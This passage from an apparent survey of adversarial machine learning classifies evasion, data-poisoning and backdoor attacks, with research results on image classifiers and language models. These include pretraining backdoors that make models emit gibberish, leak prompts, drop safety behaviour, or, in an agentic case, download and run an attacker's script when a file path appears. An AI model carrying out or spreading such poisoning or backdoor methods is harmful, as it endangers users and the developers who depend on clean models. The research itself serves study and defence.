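For the third goal, the attacker doesn't have to start from a real picture. Other researchers had made noise-like images that a network confidently labelled as a television. Such an image has no true label, so the condition f(x') ≠ y would be meaningless. The fourth goal combines both senses of "targeted", since the attacker chooses the input as well as the label. Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits. They calculated how each pixel affected the score of each class and changed the pixels most useful for producing the chosen label. They could make the network label any digit as any other with 97.1% success, changing about 4% of the pixels on average.

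Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, separated the two meanings. They kept "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the inputs and added a property, error specificity, for the labels. An attack is error-specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and error-generic if any wrong label will do. They explain in a footnote that they avoided Papernot and colleagues' naming because readers could confuse it with the older one.

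Biggio and Roli repeated the footnote almost word for word a year later, but one diagram in their paper still uses the headings "Targeted evasion" and "Indiscriminate evasion" for what its caption calls error-specific and error-generic attacks. Other authors have not settled on one usage either. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) defines targeted poisoning by the input, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines it by the label.

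### A classifier for ten road signs

Suppose a car's camera system sorts road signs into ten classes, including "stop", "give way" and several speed limits. An attacker can care about one sign or many, and can want a chosen wrong label or any wrong label:

| | A chosen wrong label (error-specific) | Any wrong label (error-generic) |
|---|---|---|
| **One input (targeted)** | The stop sign at one junction becomes "speed limit 80" | The stop sign at one junction becomes anything but "stop" |
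| **Many inputs (indiscriminate)** | Stop signs everywhere become "speed limit 80" | Signs of every kind get wrong labels |

The Berkeley sense of "targeted" covers the attacks in the top row, and the image-classifier sense covers those in the left column. If an attacker wants cars to ignore one stop sign and doesn't care what label the sign gets, the attack is targeted in the Berkeley sense but untargeted in the image-classifier sense.

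The example is also hard to place on the security violation axis. A spam filter can make two kinds of error, but the sign classifier can make 90, because each of the ten signs has nine wrong labels. No sign is hostile, so it is unclear which of these errors are false negatives.

One could treat "stop" as the positive class. Missing a stop sign would then be a false negative, and seeing one that isn't there would be a false positive. These two kinds cover 18 of the 90 errors. The other 72 include reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, which could kill someone.

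The problem does not arise in every system with many classes. A malware detector might have nine classes for families of malware and one for harmless programs. Here too, 72 of the 90 errors are neither false negatives nor false positives, but these errors only confuse one family of malware with another, so the detector still blocks the program. As *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out, the defender of such a system may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

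Another option is to treat the altered image as the hostile input, which makes any successful adversarial example an integrity violation. Papernot and colleagues did classify all four of their goals under integrity. But this ignores the effects of the error. In their 2016 survey, Papernot and colleagues themselves suggest that forcing a self-driving car to stop could block a highway and so deny service to everyone on it. The option also fails for poisoning, where the model may mislabel a sign that nobody has altered.

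(The survey also counts false positives in face recognition as integrity violations, which seems to reverse the Berkeley definition. The difference is mostly one of vocabulary. In face recognition a "positive" is normally a match, so a false positive lets an impostor in, and the Berkeley group would have called it a false negative.)

Muñoz-González and colleagues, and later Biggio and Roli, count errors that leave the system's normal operation intact as integrity violations and errors that disrupt it as availability violations. This distinction works with any number of classes, but it makes the type of violation depend largely on how widespread the errors are, which the specificity axis was supposed to measure.

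It also leaves room for disagreement. In one experiment, Muñoz-González and colleagues poisoned a digit classifier so that it would label 8s as 3s. Poisoning less than 4% of the training data raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50% and left the other digits largely unaffected. They called this a targeted availability attack. Someone who only needed the 8s on one form to pass as 3s might call the same result an integrity violation, and Muñoz-González and colleagues do say that error-specific attacks can violate either integrity or availability.

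### Poisoning aimed at one picture

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea of the focused attack on SpamBayes to images. The attacker tries to make the retrained network misclassify one chosen picture, without altering that picture or mislabelling any training data.

Suppose the chosen picture *u* shows a fish and the attacker wants the label "dog". The attacker takes a picture of a dog, *b*, and changes it slightly into a poison image *p* that minimises

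```
‖g(p) − g(u)‖² + β · ‖p − b‖²
```

where *g* gives the values in the network's second-to-last layer and β sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps *p* looking like a dog, so that a person will label it as one. The first gives it nearly the same internal values as the fish. When the last layer is retrained, the boundary between the classes moves to put *p* among the dogs, and the fish moves with it.

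In the main experiment, the researchers retrained only the last layer of a network, on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poison image. They repeated this for 1,099 chosen pictures and succeeded every time, partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit any poison image exactly. Accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, so a defence like RONI, which looks for training examples that lower accuracy, would not help.

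The attack was harder when the researchers retrained every layer of a smaller network. A single poison image failed because the early layers learned to tell it apart from the chosen picture. With 50 poison images, each containing a faint copy of the chosen picture, the attack made the network label a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The researchers counted an attack as a success only if the network gave the label they wanted, so the attack was targeted in both senses. Their network still started from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) later removed this limitation by poisoning networks trained from scratch.

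### Poisoning aimed at a group

An attacker may want more than one error without wanting to ruin the whole model. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe such an attack with a filter function *F*, which is 1 for inputs in the chosen group and 0 for all others. They measure

```
target damage      = rise in the error rate where F(x) = 1
collateral damage  = rise in the error rate where F(x) = 0
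```

and the attacker wants the first to be large and the second small. If *F* selects a single input, this is an ordinary targeted attack. If it selects everything, Jagielski and colleagues call it an availability attack. In their vocabulary, "availability" has become the opposite of "targeted", whereas the Berkeley scheme had a class for attacks that were both.

To choose a group, the attacker trains a similar model on similar data and looks for clusters of inputs that the model represents similarly. The attacker then adds examples from one cluster to the victim's training data with a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, 126 planted pictures in a training set of about 25,000 raised the error rate on one cluster by 74 percentage points. Collateral damage averaged 1.3 points for the five worst-hit clusters. These were the most vulnerable of 100 clusters,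 and the damage to the targeted clusters fell to about 16 points when the attacker found them with a different type of network.

The group can also be one that people would recognise. On census data, the researchers cut an income-prediction model's accuracy for Black women who had finished high school from 91.4% to 76.7%.

The attack is error-generic, because any wrong label counts as damage. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker could also demand a particular label, so a subpopulation attack can be in either column of the road-sign table, between the two rows.

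The difficulty of such an attack depends on how similar the inputs are, as well as how many there are. Jagielski and colleagues used an existing method, Witches' Brew, to attack sets of 30 pictures. It changed the labels of 13.4% of the pictures when all 30 came from one cluster, but only 7.2% when they came from random places within a class. The labels of similar inputs tend to change together, so the attacker gets some of the errors with little extra effort.

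### Chosen outputs from language models

For many requests to a language model there is no single right answer, so "any wrong output" has no clear meaning. A more general way to state the attacker's goal is

```
f(x) is in T,   for every x in S
```

where *S* is the set of inputs the attacker cares about and *T* the set of outputs the attacker will accept. Specificity describes the size of *S*, and error specificity describes the size of *T*.

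In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) chose one kind of task for *S*, such as writing a poem from a title, and outputs containing a chosen word, such as "Guatemala", for *T*. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned 12 open models on the combined set. A poem that mentions Guatemala is not wrong, but the attacker wants the model to keep mentioning it. The poem attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across all settings, and in the best setting for each model it exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12. The planted content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks.

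Sun and colleagues also varied *T*. In one version they planted a single word, and in another they planted various words from a category and accepted any of them. The category version worked better when the planted words were years, but the single-word version worked far better when they were people's names. A larger *T* can't make the attacker's goal harder, since an attacker who would accept any name can plant just one. The results probably differ because of how easily a model learns a pattern from ten examples.

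A model can also learn a chosen error and then make different ones. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. When the test compared only the true and the false capital, the models preferred the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time. They then used the same models in a game with eight cities on cards. The model answered seven questions, each asking whether the capital was among four of the cities, and a fixed rule picked a card based on the answers.

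The false capital was picked only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. Other errors also increased. With Gemma-2-9B, the share of correct picks fell by 26.4 points, but the false capital gained only 10.3, so most of the new errors were cities the attacker had never mentioned. Tian and Rizoiu explain that if some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the answers together may fit a third city better than either.

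## Indiscriminate degradation by poisoned training data

An attacker who doesn't care which inputs a model gets wrong can try to lower its overall accuracy, as the dictionary attack did to SpamBayes. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) and *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) both sort poisoning into targeted, backdoor and indiscriminate attacks. The 2022 paper describes indiscriminate attacks as compromising availability by reducing accuracy on test data. By this definition, a missed spam message damages availability as much as a blocked legitimate email, since each lowers accuracy by the same amount.

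### How much bad data a learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out a limit that applies to every learning algorithm. In their model, an adversary supplies each training example with probability β, and otherwise the example is genuine. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state. The learner must find a rule with an error rate below ε on each of two classes. For almost any set of candidate rules, no learner can reliably do this if

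```
β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)
```

For ε = 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. More data or computing time doesn't help.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose a filter only ever receives four messages, A, B, C and D. A is always spam and D is always legitimate. One of B and C is spam and the other is legitimate, and the filter has to learn which.

| | B is the spam | C is the spam |
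|---|---|---|
| Genuine spam | 90% A, 10% B | 90% A, 10% C |
| What the adversary adds to the spam examples | C | B |
| Average result in 11 spam examples | 9 A, 1 B, 1 C | 9 A, 1 B, 1 C |

The adversary does the same to the legitimate examples, which become 9 D, 1 B and 1 C in both situations, so the filter can only guess which situation it is in. If it guesses wrong, it misses 10% of the spam and blocks 10% of the legitimate mail.

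In their 2010 survey of attacks, Barreno and colleagues list this result under both integrity and availability, and under both targeted and indiscriminate attacks. Their only explanation is that the analysis broadly concerns all of them, but the example suggests why. A wrong guess produces both false negatives and false positives, and the bound is the same whichever the attacker wanted. All the errors also fall on two messages, which would suit a targeted attack.

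The bound describes a worst case, with data chosen to make learning as hard as possible, so 9% poison won't necessarily push a real filter below 90% accuracy. Kearns and Li also showed that if the set of possible rules is finite, a learner can succeed when β is below ε/4, or 2.5% in this example, by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. Finding that rule may take impractically long, though. Random labelling mistakes are much less harmful, and some learners can tolerate them in almost half of the examples.

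Learners trained on only one class tolerate far fewer malicious examples. Polygraph, for instance, learned its worm signatures from worm samples alone, and each signature required a whole set of strings to be present. For rules of this general form with *n* possible features, the tolerable share of malicious examples is below ε/(*n* − 1). With 101 features and ε = 10%, this limit is 0.1%.

### Choosing the poison

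To attack a real model, the attacker needs a way to find harmful training examples. Researchers usually write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

```
choose P to maximise     Loss(V, w*)
where w* minimises       Loss(T and P together, w)
```

*T* is the clean training data, *P* is the poison, and *V* is a separate set of clean data on which the attacker measures the damage. The victim trains on *T* and *P* to get the weights *w\**. The poison affects the loss on *V* only through these weights, so the attacker has to predict how each change in the poison would change the trained model.

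Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, solved this for support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Moving one training point slightly usually changes such a classifier smoothly, so the attacker can calculate the effect. The attack has four steps:

1. Copy an example from one class and give it the label of the other.
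2. Train the classifier with this example included.
3. Calculate which small change to the example would most increase the loss on *V*.
4. Make the change and go back to step 2, until the loss stops rising.

The researchers tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poison image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. In one of these runs, the lower part of a 7 labelled "1" gradually straightened until it looked more like a 1. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the aim as misclassifying as many test samples as possible, so the attack is indiscriminate in that sense.

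Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows all the training data, and their results varied a lot between runs. Their tiny training set also made the attack more effective. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, kept the poison at 3% and found that this attack did less damage as the training set grew.

### Damage to neural networks

Lu and colleagues also found that older attacks barely affected neural networks trained on full datasets. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, the best of them lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points and took 2,153 hours to run. Their own attack trains a second network to produce all the poison at once. It updates this network once for every 20 updates of the victim model, so that the poison works against a model that has had time to adapt to it. The poison images keep their correct labels.

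A year later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, developed a stronger method. They first made a bad model by altering a good model's weights directly, and then looked for poison that would lead ordinary training to those weights. This table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with the amount of poison as a percentage of the clean data:

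| Network and data | Accuracy without poison | 2022 attack, 3% poison | 2023 attack, 3% poison | 2023 attack, 10% poison | 2023 attack, 100% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

ResNet-18 still labelled about 77% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly even when it was trained on as much poisoned data as clean data, partly because the bad model that the attack was designed to reproduce was only 21.7 points worse than the good one.

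The digit results also depend on poison images whose pixel values can fall outside the normal range. When the researchers forced the values back into that range, the damage from 3% poisoned data fell from 9.6 points to 5.9. A defence that removes unusual training examples reduced it further, to 4.4.

The 2023 paper also explains why a given bad model may be out of reach. Each training example pulls the weights in some direction, and training settles where the pulls cancel out:

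```
average pull of clean data + (poison / clean data) · average pull of poison = 0
```

In logistic regression, a poison example can pull towards the bad model with a strength of at most about 0.28, measured along the bad model's weights. If the clean data pull the other way with an average strength of 0.14, the attacker needs at least half as much poison as clean data to produce that model. Least-squares regression has no such minimum, because an example can pull arbitrarily hard if it is extreme enough.

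Lu and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need poison equal to at least 129% of the clean data to produce the bad CIFAR-10 model exactly. But poisoning at 3% caused nearly two-thirds of the intended damage, so an attacker can do a lot of harm without producing that model.

Making a network misclassify one chosen picture takes much less poison than causing errors everywhere. Shafahi and colleagues used one poison image in their main experiment and a few dozen in a harder one. Presumably so few are enough because the poison only has to outweigh the clean examples near that picture, and a large network can bend its decision boundary there without changing much else. Poison meant to cause errors everywhere has to compete with all the clean data.

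Indiscriminate attacks are also easier to notice. A developer who keeps some clean test data would see accuracy fall by 14 points, whereas the attack on a single picture barely changed it. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* notes that most indiscriminate attacks would therefore fail if an outside company trained the model and the customer checked it before use.

### Pictures that a model can't learn from

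The attacker may also be someone whose data a developer has taken without permission. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed that people slightly alter their photos before posting them online, so that a model trained on the photos learns nothing useful. If every training example has been altered this way, the clean data *T* drops out of the two-level problem, and no clean examples counteract the poison.

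The method relies on the fact that a network learns by correcting its errors. Where an adversarial example increases the model's error, Huang, Ma and colleagues add noise that brings it close to zero, so that the model has almost nothing to correct:

```
choose noise d and weights w to minimise   Loss(x + d, y, w)
with no pixel changed by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255
```

The method alternates between training a model for a few steps and adjusting the noise, until the model classifies nearly all the altered pictures correctly. The noise can differ for every picture or be one pattern for each class. If every bird picture contains the same faint pattern, a network can learn to recognise the pattern instead of the bird, and it then fails on ordinary pictures of birds.

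With noise that differed for every picture, ResNet-18 reached these accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

| Share of training pictures altered | Trained on all the pictures | Trained on the unaltered ones only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

The method ruins the model only if nearly all the pictures are altered. When 80% were altered, the model did slightly better with those pictures than without them. Altering some of the data therefore has much the same effect as withholding it, which may be all its owners want.

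A more recent method can make a model less accurate than it would be if trained on the clean data alone. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports an accuracy of 69.7% when its altered pictures were added to a clean half of the training set, compared with 91.2% for the clean half alone.

An individual can also use the 2021 method to hide from face recognition. Huang, Ma and colleagues altered the photos of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face-recognition dataset. A model trained on the dataset recognised those 50 people in clean photos 16% of the time, and everyone else 86% of the time. It could still tell fairly well whether two photos from this group showed the same person, because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's photos.

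These uses reverse the usual roles in the Berkeley scheme. The owner of the photos is the attacker and the developer is the victim. The owner causes an availability violation, but does so to protect privacy. The 2011 definition of a privacy violation doesn't cover the threat the owner faces, because the owner wants to keep the information from ever reaching the learner. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such tools, lists both "data availability attacks" and "availability protection" among the names for this research. Specificity depends on how many people alter their photos. The damage is indiscriminate if everyone does, but if only one person does, the errors concern only that person.

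### How long the protection lasts

Data owners have to act first because they can't change a photo after someone has copied it, while a developer can wait for better training methods. Critics cited by Lu and colleagues in 2022 said this research gives "a false sense of security".

The original paper had already found that adversarial training counteracts error-minimising noise. In adversarial training, a developer adds error-increasing noise to the training pictures. This raised accuracy on fully altered CIFAR-10 data to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) addressed this weakness with noise that keeps the error low even during adversarial training.

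Pretrained models are a more serious problem, because most developers now start from one. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. On fully altered CIFAR-10 data with the 2021 noise, it reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 84.1% on clean data. With noise from another method it reached 82.7%, so that noise gave almost no protection. A pretrained model already recognises many real features of objects, so it relies less on the artificial patterns.

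Li and colleagues designed stronger noise by adding the pattern for one class to pictures of another and adjusting it until a pretrained model classified the pictures by the pattern instead of their content. Training on pictures with this noise reduced accuracy to 14.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Moderate JPEG compression barely weakened the noise. At the heaviest compression they tested, accuracy rose to 68.1%, compared with 74.0% for clean pictures compressed equally. They point out that such compression visibly damages the pictures, but a developer might accept that to use the data.

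*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) likewise found that existing methods held up poorly against five defences, and it proposed a new method that did better than 12 earlier ones. Each new method has so far been tested mainly against defences that already existed, so these results can't show how long its protection will last.

### Nightshade

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar tool for artists to use against image generators. The tool slightly changes a picture of a dog, for example, so that a model represents it internally as a cat, while the caption remains "dog". A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for a dog. The method resembles that of Shafahi and colleagues, but it corrupts a whole concept instead of one picture's label.

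Fewer than 100 poison images were enough to corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. Such models train on enormous collections of images, but only a small fraction show any particular concept, so the poison has less clean data to compete with. The damage also spreads to related concepts. Attacking many concepts at once made the model lose much of its general ability to produce meaningful images, so an attack on a group of prompts can become indiscriminate.

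Unlike the 2021 noise, Nightshade is meant to harm models even when most of their training data is clean. Its developers wanted to make it costly for companies to ignore artists who refuse permission. Because the pictures are already public, the artists are defending control over their use more than secrecy. But as with other tools of this kind, model developers can try to clean the pictures before training. In 2025, Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that detects and removes Nightshade's changes.

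## Backdoors

Nightshade makes an image generator draw cats for everyone who asks for a dog. Another attacker may want a model to work normally until a chosen signal appears in the input. Researchers call such planted behaviour a backdoor and the signal its trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a string of odd characters or an ordinary first name.

### Normal on clean inputs, wrong on triggered ones

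Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a neural network. The customer tests the finished network on private validation data and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some level *a\**. Let *f* be the network that an honest company would deliver and *f'* the backdoored one, and let *P(x)* be 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker needs

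```
clean inputs:       accuracy of f' on the validation data ≥ a*
triggered inputs:   f'(x) = l(x) ≠ f(x),   for every x with P(x) = 1
```

where *l(x)* is the label that the attacker wants for *x*.

An attacker who could redesign the network might add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the answer. Here the customer chooses the design, so the attacker has to produce the same behaviour through the weights alone. Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training data. They copied some of the pictures, added the trigger to the copies, and changed the labels to the ones they wanted.

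On handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in normal images. The researchers tested all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of images. Another version of the attack made the network read every digit as the next one up. That network had a slightly lower error rate on clean images than the one without the backdoor (0.48% against 0.50%), so a customer choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the backdoored network.

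They then attacked a network that finds American road signs in photos and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings:

| Trigger on the sign | Label the attacker wants | Accuracy on clean signs | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | "Speed limit" for stop signs | 89.3% | 90.3% of stop signs become speed limits |
| Picture of a bomb | "Speed limit" for stop signs | 87.1% | 94.2% of stop signs become speed limits |
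| Picture of a flower | "Speed limit" for stop signs | 90.2% | 93.7% of stop signs become speed limits |
| Yellow square | Any wrong label, for all signs | 86.4% | Accuracy falls to 1.3% |

The network without a backdoor correctly classified 82.0% of the signs with yellow squares, so the squares themselves did little to lower its accuracy. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

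Retraining did not remove the backdoor. When the researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. For a network that never had a backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The Swedish network sorted signs into five new classes that did not include "speed limit", so the attacker could no longer cause that answer and could only raise the error rate.

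### How specific a trigger is

Gu and colleagues call a backdoor targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. This distinction, called error specificity, suits backdoors well. Backdoors are much harder to classify on the older axis, which concerns the inputs.

The backdoor affects none of the inputs that people would ordinarily send, because no normal digit image has the bright pixel. But the attacker can get nearly any image misclassified by adding the pixel. The contractor who poisoned SpamBayes to block a rival's bid had to choose the target before the filter retrained. With a backdoor, the attacker can wait until the model is in use to choose, and can then target one stop sign or thousands.

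Later work classifies backdoors in different ways. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), defines specificity by whether an attack affects particular samples or any sample, but lists backdoor attacks separately from targeted and indiscriminate ones. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in a taxonomy for the American standards agency NIST, describe backdoors as violating integrity "on a small set of target samples", but explain a few pages later that the classifier will mislabel any image that contains the trigger. The small set is presumably the samples an attacker is expected to use, although the backdoor would work on many more.

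The filter function of Jagielski and colleagues gives a neater description of backdoors. If *F(x)* is 1 for inputs with the trigger, a backdoor is an attack on the subpopulation of those inputs, with high target damage and almost no collateral damage. Unusually, this subpopulation may be empty until the attacker adds an input to it.

The attacker usually has to tamper with the training data and later add the trigger to inputs. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both, but a newer backdoor does not need control of the inputs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used any file path containing the word "anthropic" as a trigger. Someone who works on a computer with such paths will mention them in ordinary requests, so the attacker never has to add the trigger. How specific this attack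 is depends on whose computers have the paths. It could affect every request that one company's staff make about those files and nobody else's, which would make it targeted in the 2006 sense of an attack on a single service.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

Clean data do little to prevent a backdoor, because they rarely contain the trigger and so rarely counteract what the model learns about it from the poisoned data. The limit that Kearns and Li proved doesn't help the defender either, because it concerns errors on inputs drawn from the natural distribution, where a backdoored model may make hardly any.

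*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poison a language model's pretraining data must contain for a backdoor to work. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

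They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They judged success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

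The larger models trained on far more clean text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to stop refusing requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

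This undercuts the hope that a larger dataset would dilute the poison. But the pretraining experiments stopped before the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot, so they don't show whether the gibberish would survive in a finished product. In a related experiment, with a trigger that switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

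Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, they took a network that could already read digits and trained it further on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7". They also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Afterwards, the patch made the network read a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the rate stayed at 0.3% or less.

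In the poisoned pictures, low digits and the patch always occur together, so a network trained only on those pictures could associate either one with the label "7". The clean pictures show low digits with other labels, so only the patch still predicts "7". They also change the attack's specificity, because the trigger now works on digits that the attacker never poisoned.

Language models gave similar results. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for as many steps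 on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

They explain this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

```
L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))
```

*n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises *L* to 0.76 if *q* = 1, but leaves it at 0.03 if they are unrelated (*q* = 0). Consistent with this, German answers stayed at 0% in the experiment when general instruction data replaced the clean lists.

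These findings don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues, whose models always trained on clean data as well as poison. But they come from fine-tuning small models, and nobody yet knows whether they hold for pretraining. A screening test like RONI would miss a backdoor because the known mail it checks against doesn't contain the trigger. A developer who instead tested a suspicious batch by training a trial model on it alone might also find nothing.

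### What the trigger sets off

Vassilev and colleagues list backdoors in classifiers only under integrity. Cinà and colleagues, like Muñoz-González and colleagues before them, expect an integrity violation to leave normal operation intact, and the label seems natural under that view. Every backdoor is built to leave normal operation intact on clean inputs, whatever the trigger does, so the label then describes how the backdoor stays hidden but not the harm it causes.

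The backdoor that produces gibberish is a better match for availability. Souly and colleagues call it a denial-of-service attack, because a user whose prompt contains the trigger gets no usable answer. An attacker who types the trigger into a private chat disrupts only their own session. To harm other people, the attacker has to get the trigger into their inputs, for example through a web page that their chatbot reads. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, suggest that publishers might want to put a trigger on their own pages to stop chatbots from using the text.

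Zhang and colleagues compared four goals in a single design. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then gave them clean training in following instructions and behaving safely. The last column of the table applies the Berkeley categories to their results:

| Goal | Trigger? | Did the effect survive the later training? | Violation |
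|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: the model writes gibberish | Yes | Yes, on up to 100% of triggered prompts | Availability |
| Prompt theft: the model repeats the confidential text it was given | Yes | Yes, and most strongly in the larger models | Privacy |
| Removal of safety behaviour: the model complies with harmful requests | Yes | Not measurably | Integrity, since hostile requests get through |
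| Belief manipulation: the model prefers one product or states a chosen falsehood | No | Yes | Integrity, if that means correctness |

Three of the four attacks are backdoors, and each aims at a different violation. The fourth, belief manipulation, needs no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the subject. Denial of service was the most durable attack, surviving even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, which is still about a million tokens.

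In the failed attack, the trigger often reduced the models' answers to incoherent text but did not make the models measurably less safe. Zhang and colleagues think their models may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour. An attacker trying to violate integrity would have achieved something closer to a denial of service.

Some backdoors don't produce a wrong output. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes one that makes a model reason for much longer but still reach the correct answer, so the victim pays for unnecessary computing time. This doesn't strictly meet the condition *f'(x)* ≠ *f(x)* in Gu and colleagues' definition, which covers only the final label. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) covers similar backdoors in image classifiers, including one in which simulated rain slows the network down. Other backdoors attack privacy, such as Feng and Tramèr's storage units,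 which keep a victim's training examples.

A backdoor doesn't have to violate integrity, availability or privacy. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is a study of Gaperon-8B, a model that has had a harmless backdoor since pretraining: nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. Researchers can use the model to see how a trigger works inside a network without creating a dangerous model. In most of the later layers, tests for the language of the text still indicated English after the trigger, so a defender looking there for signs of French would have missed the switch. If an attacker planted the same backdoor in a customer service chatbot, it would violate availability, because customers who can't read French would lose the use of the chatbot.

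Hu and colleagues went beyond text. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the model download a script from the attacker's website and run it. After all the clean training, the share of triggered requests on which this happened at least once in 32 attempts was as follows:

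| Model size | File path as the trigger | Rare string of characters as the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

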